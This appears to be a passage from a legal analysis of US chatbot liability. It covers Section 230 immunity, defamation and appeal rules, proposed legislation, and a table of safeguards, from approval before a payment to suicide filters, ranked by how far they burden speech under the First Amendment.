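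Miller (2026) suggested in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the Tumbler Ridge cases might settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. But if OpenAI succeeds in moving the cases to British Columbia, the Canadian court will probably not apply American free speech or online immunity law, so the company might be giving up both defences for a more convenient trial.

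The closest rulings on Section 230 concern advertising. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in California treated it as a question of fact whether Meta's tools had contributed enough to the advertisements for Meta to lose immunity. The same court had held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) described how Section 230 applies to generative AI products that evaluate, transform or summarise content as still a new issue in August. Jonathan Blavin, who represented Character Technologies, co-wrote an article about the same decisions. It concludes that courts are becoming more reluctant to grant immunity early in a case if an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content, according to the summary in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin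 and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

Defamation suits follow their own First Amendment rules. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Walters*, the judge also found that the radio host, a public figure, could not show this about OpenAI. In July 2026 Google failed to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

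A company that loses on Section 230 may have to wait years to appeal. Meta argued that it could appeal immediately because the statute gives it immunity from suit, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed its appeals on August 10, 2026 (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). An AI company in a federal court in California therefore faces discovery, and possibly a trial, before an appeals court considers the defence.

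New legislation could narrow or expand immunity. Senator Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230. A White House framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If Congress adopted that recommendation, the developer in pattern B could gain the immunity that Section 230 probably does not give it. The woman would then need to show that the deployer was a separate company or that the rule did not cover deployers.

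### Which safeguards regulate speech

Courts are more tolerant of burdens on speech that apply regardless of what is said. A useful test for a safeguard is whether a jury could find it missing without deciding what the chatbot should have said. The table lists the safeguards roughly from least to most troubling under that test.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Effect on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a payment | An attempt to pay | Almost none |
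| Session limits for children | Time | Less speech, whatever the subject |
| Age checks | Opening an account | May deter adults who want privacy |
| Suspending a dangerous user | The user's conduct | Cuts off one person's access |
| Crisis referral | A mention of suicide | Adds a short factual message |
| Refusing to plan a particular crime | A request for practical help | Blocks a narrow kind of answer |
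| Never speaking approvingly of suicide | The opinion expressed | Blocks one side of a subject |

Goldman wrote in May 2025 that the First Amendment prohibits mandatory online age checks, so an app without them could not be defective. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages. Mandatory checks are harder to justify for a general assistant, because adults use it mostly for material that children may also see. A judge would more readily accept a rule that lets a company estimate ages, or apply its protections for teenagers to everyone who declines to prove their age.

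A California ruling on social media gives some support to session limits. In August 2026 a judge refused to block the state's law on addictive feeds for minors, reasoning that a personalised feed reflects the user's own interests and is not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A chatbot writes new sentences, so the comparison fits features such as memory and notifications better than the conversation itself.

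Suspending an account raises a question about the user's rights as well as the company's. Volokh's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that OpenAI may cut off a user without violating the First Amendment, but a court order to do so restricts the user's ability to create speech. Awarding damages after an injury restricts speech less directly, because the company can choose how to respond to a credible complaint, for example by limiting what the account can do. But the risk of damages still pressures companies to exclude people, so courts have reason to require strong evidence of danger before finding a company negligent for not suspending an account.

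Requiring a chatbot to give crisis referrals makes a company say something it might not have chosen to say. Courts have been fairly tolerant of required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and a telephone number fits that description. A requirement that a chatbot recommend a particular treatment would be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

The last row of the table is the most difficult because a filter that blocks approval of suicide but allows discouragement favours one viewpoint. Judges are most suspicious of rules that require this, yet the filter may be the precaution that would have saved someone's life. A court could reduce the conflict by requiring the filter only after a user has shown signs of being at risk. Novelists and philosophers could then still discuss suicide freely, and a company that ignored a user's stated intention to kill themselves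 could still be liable.

Judges should also ask jurors to state which missing safeguard caused the injury. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned an award to merchants who had lost business in a civil rights boycott, because the award did not separate losses caused by violence from those caused by protected protest. If a jury found only that a chatbot was "negligently designed," an appeals court could not tell whether the jury had blamed the missing age check or the chatbot's opinions, and the family might face a second trial.
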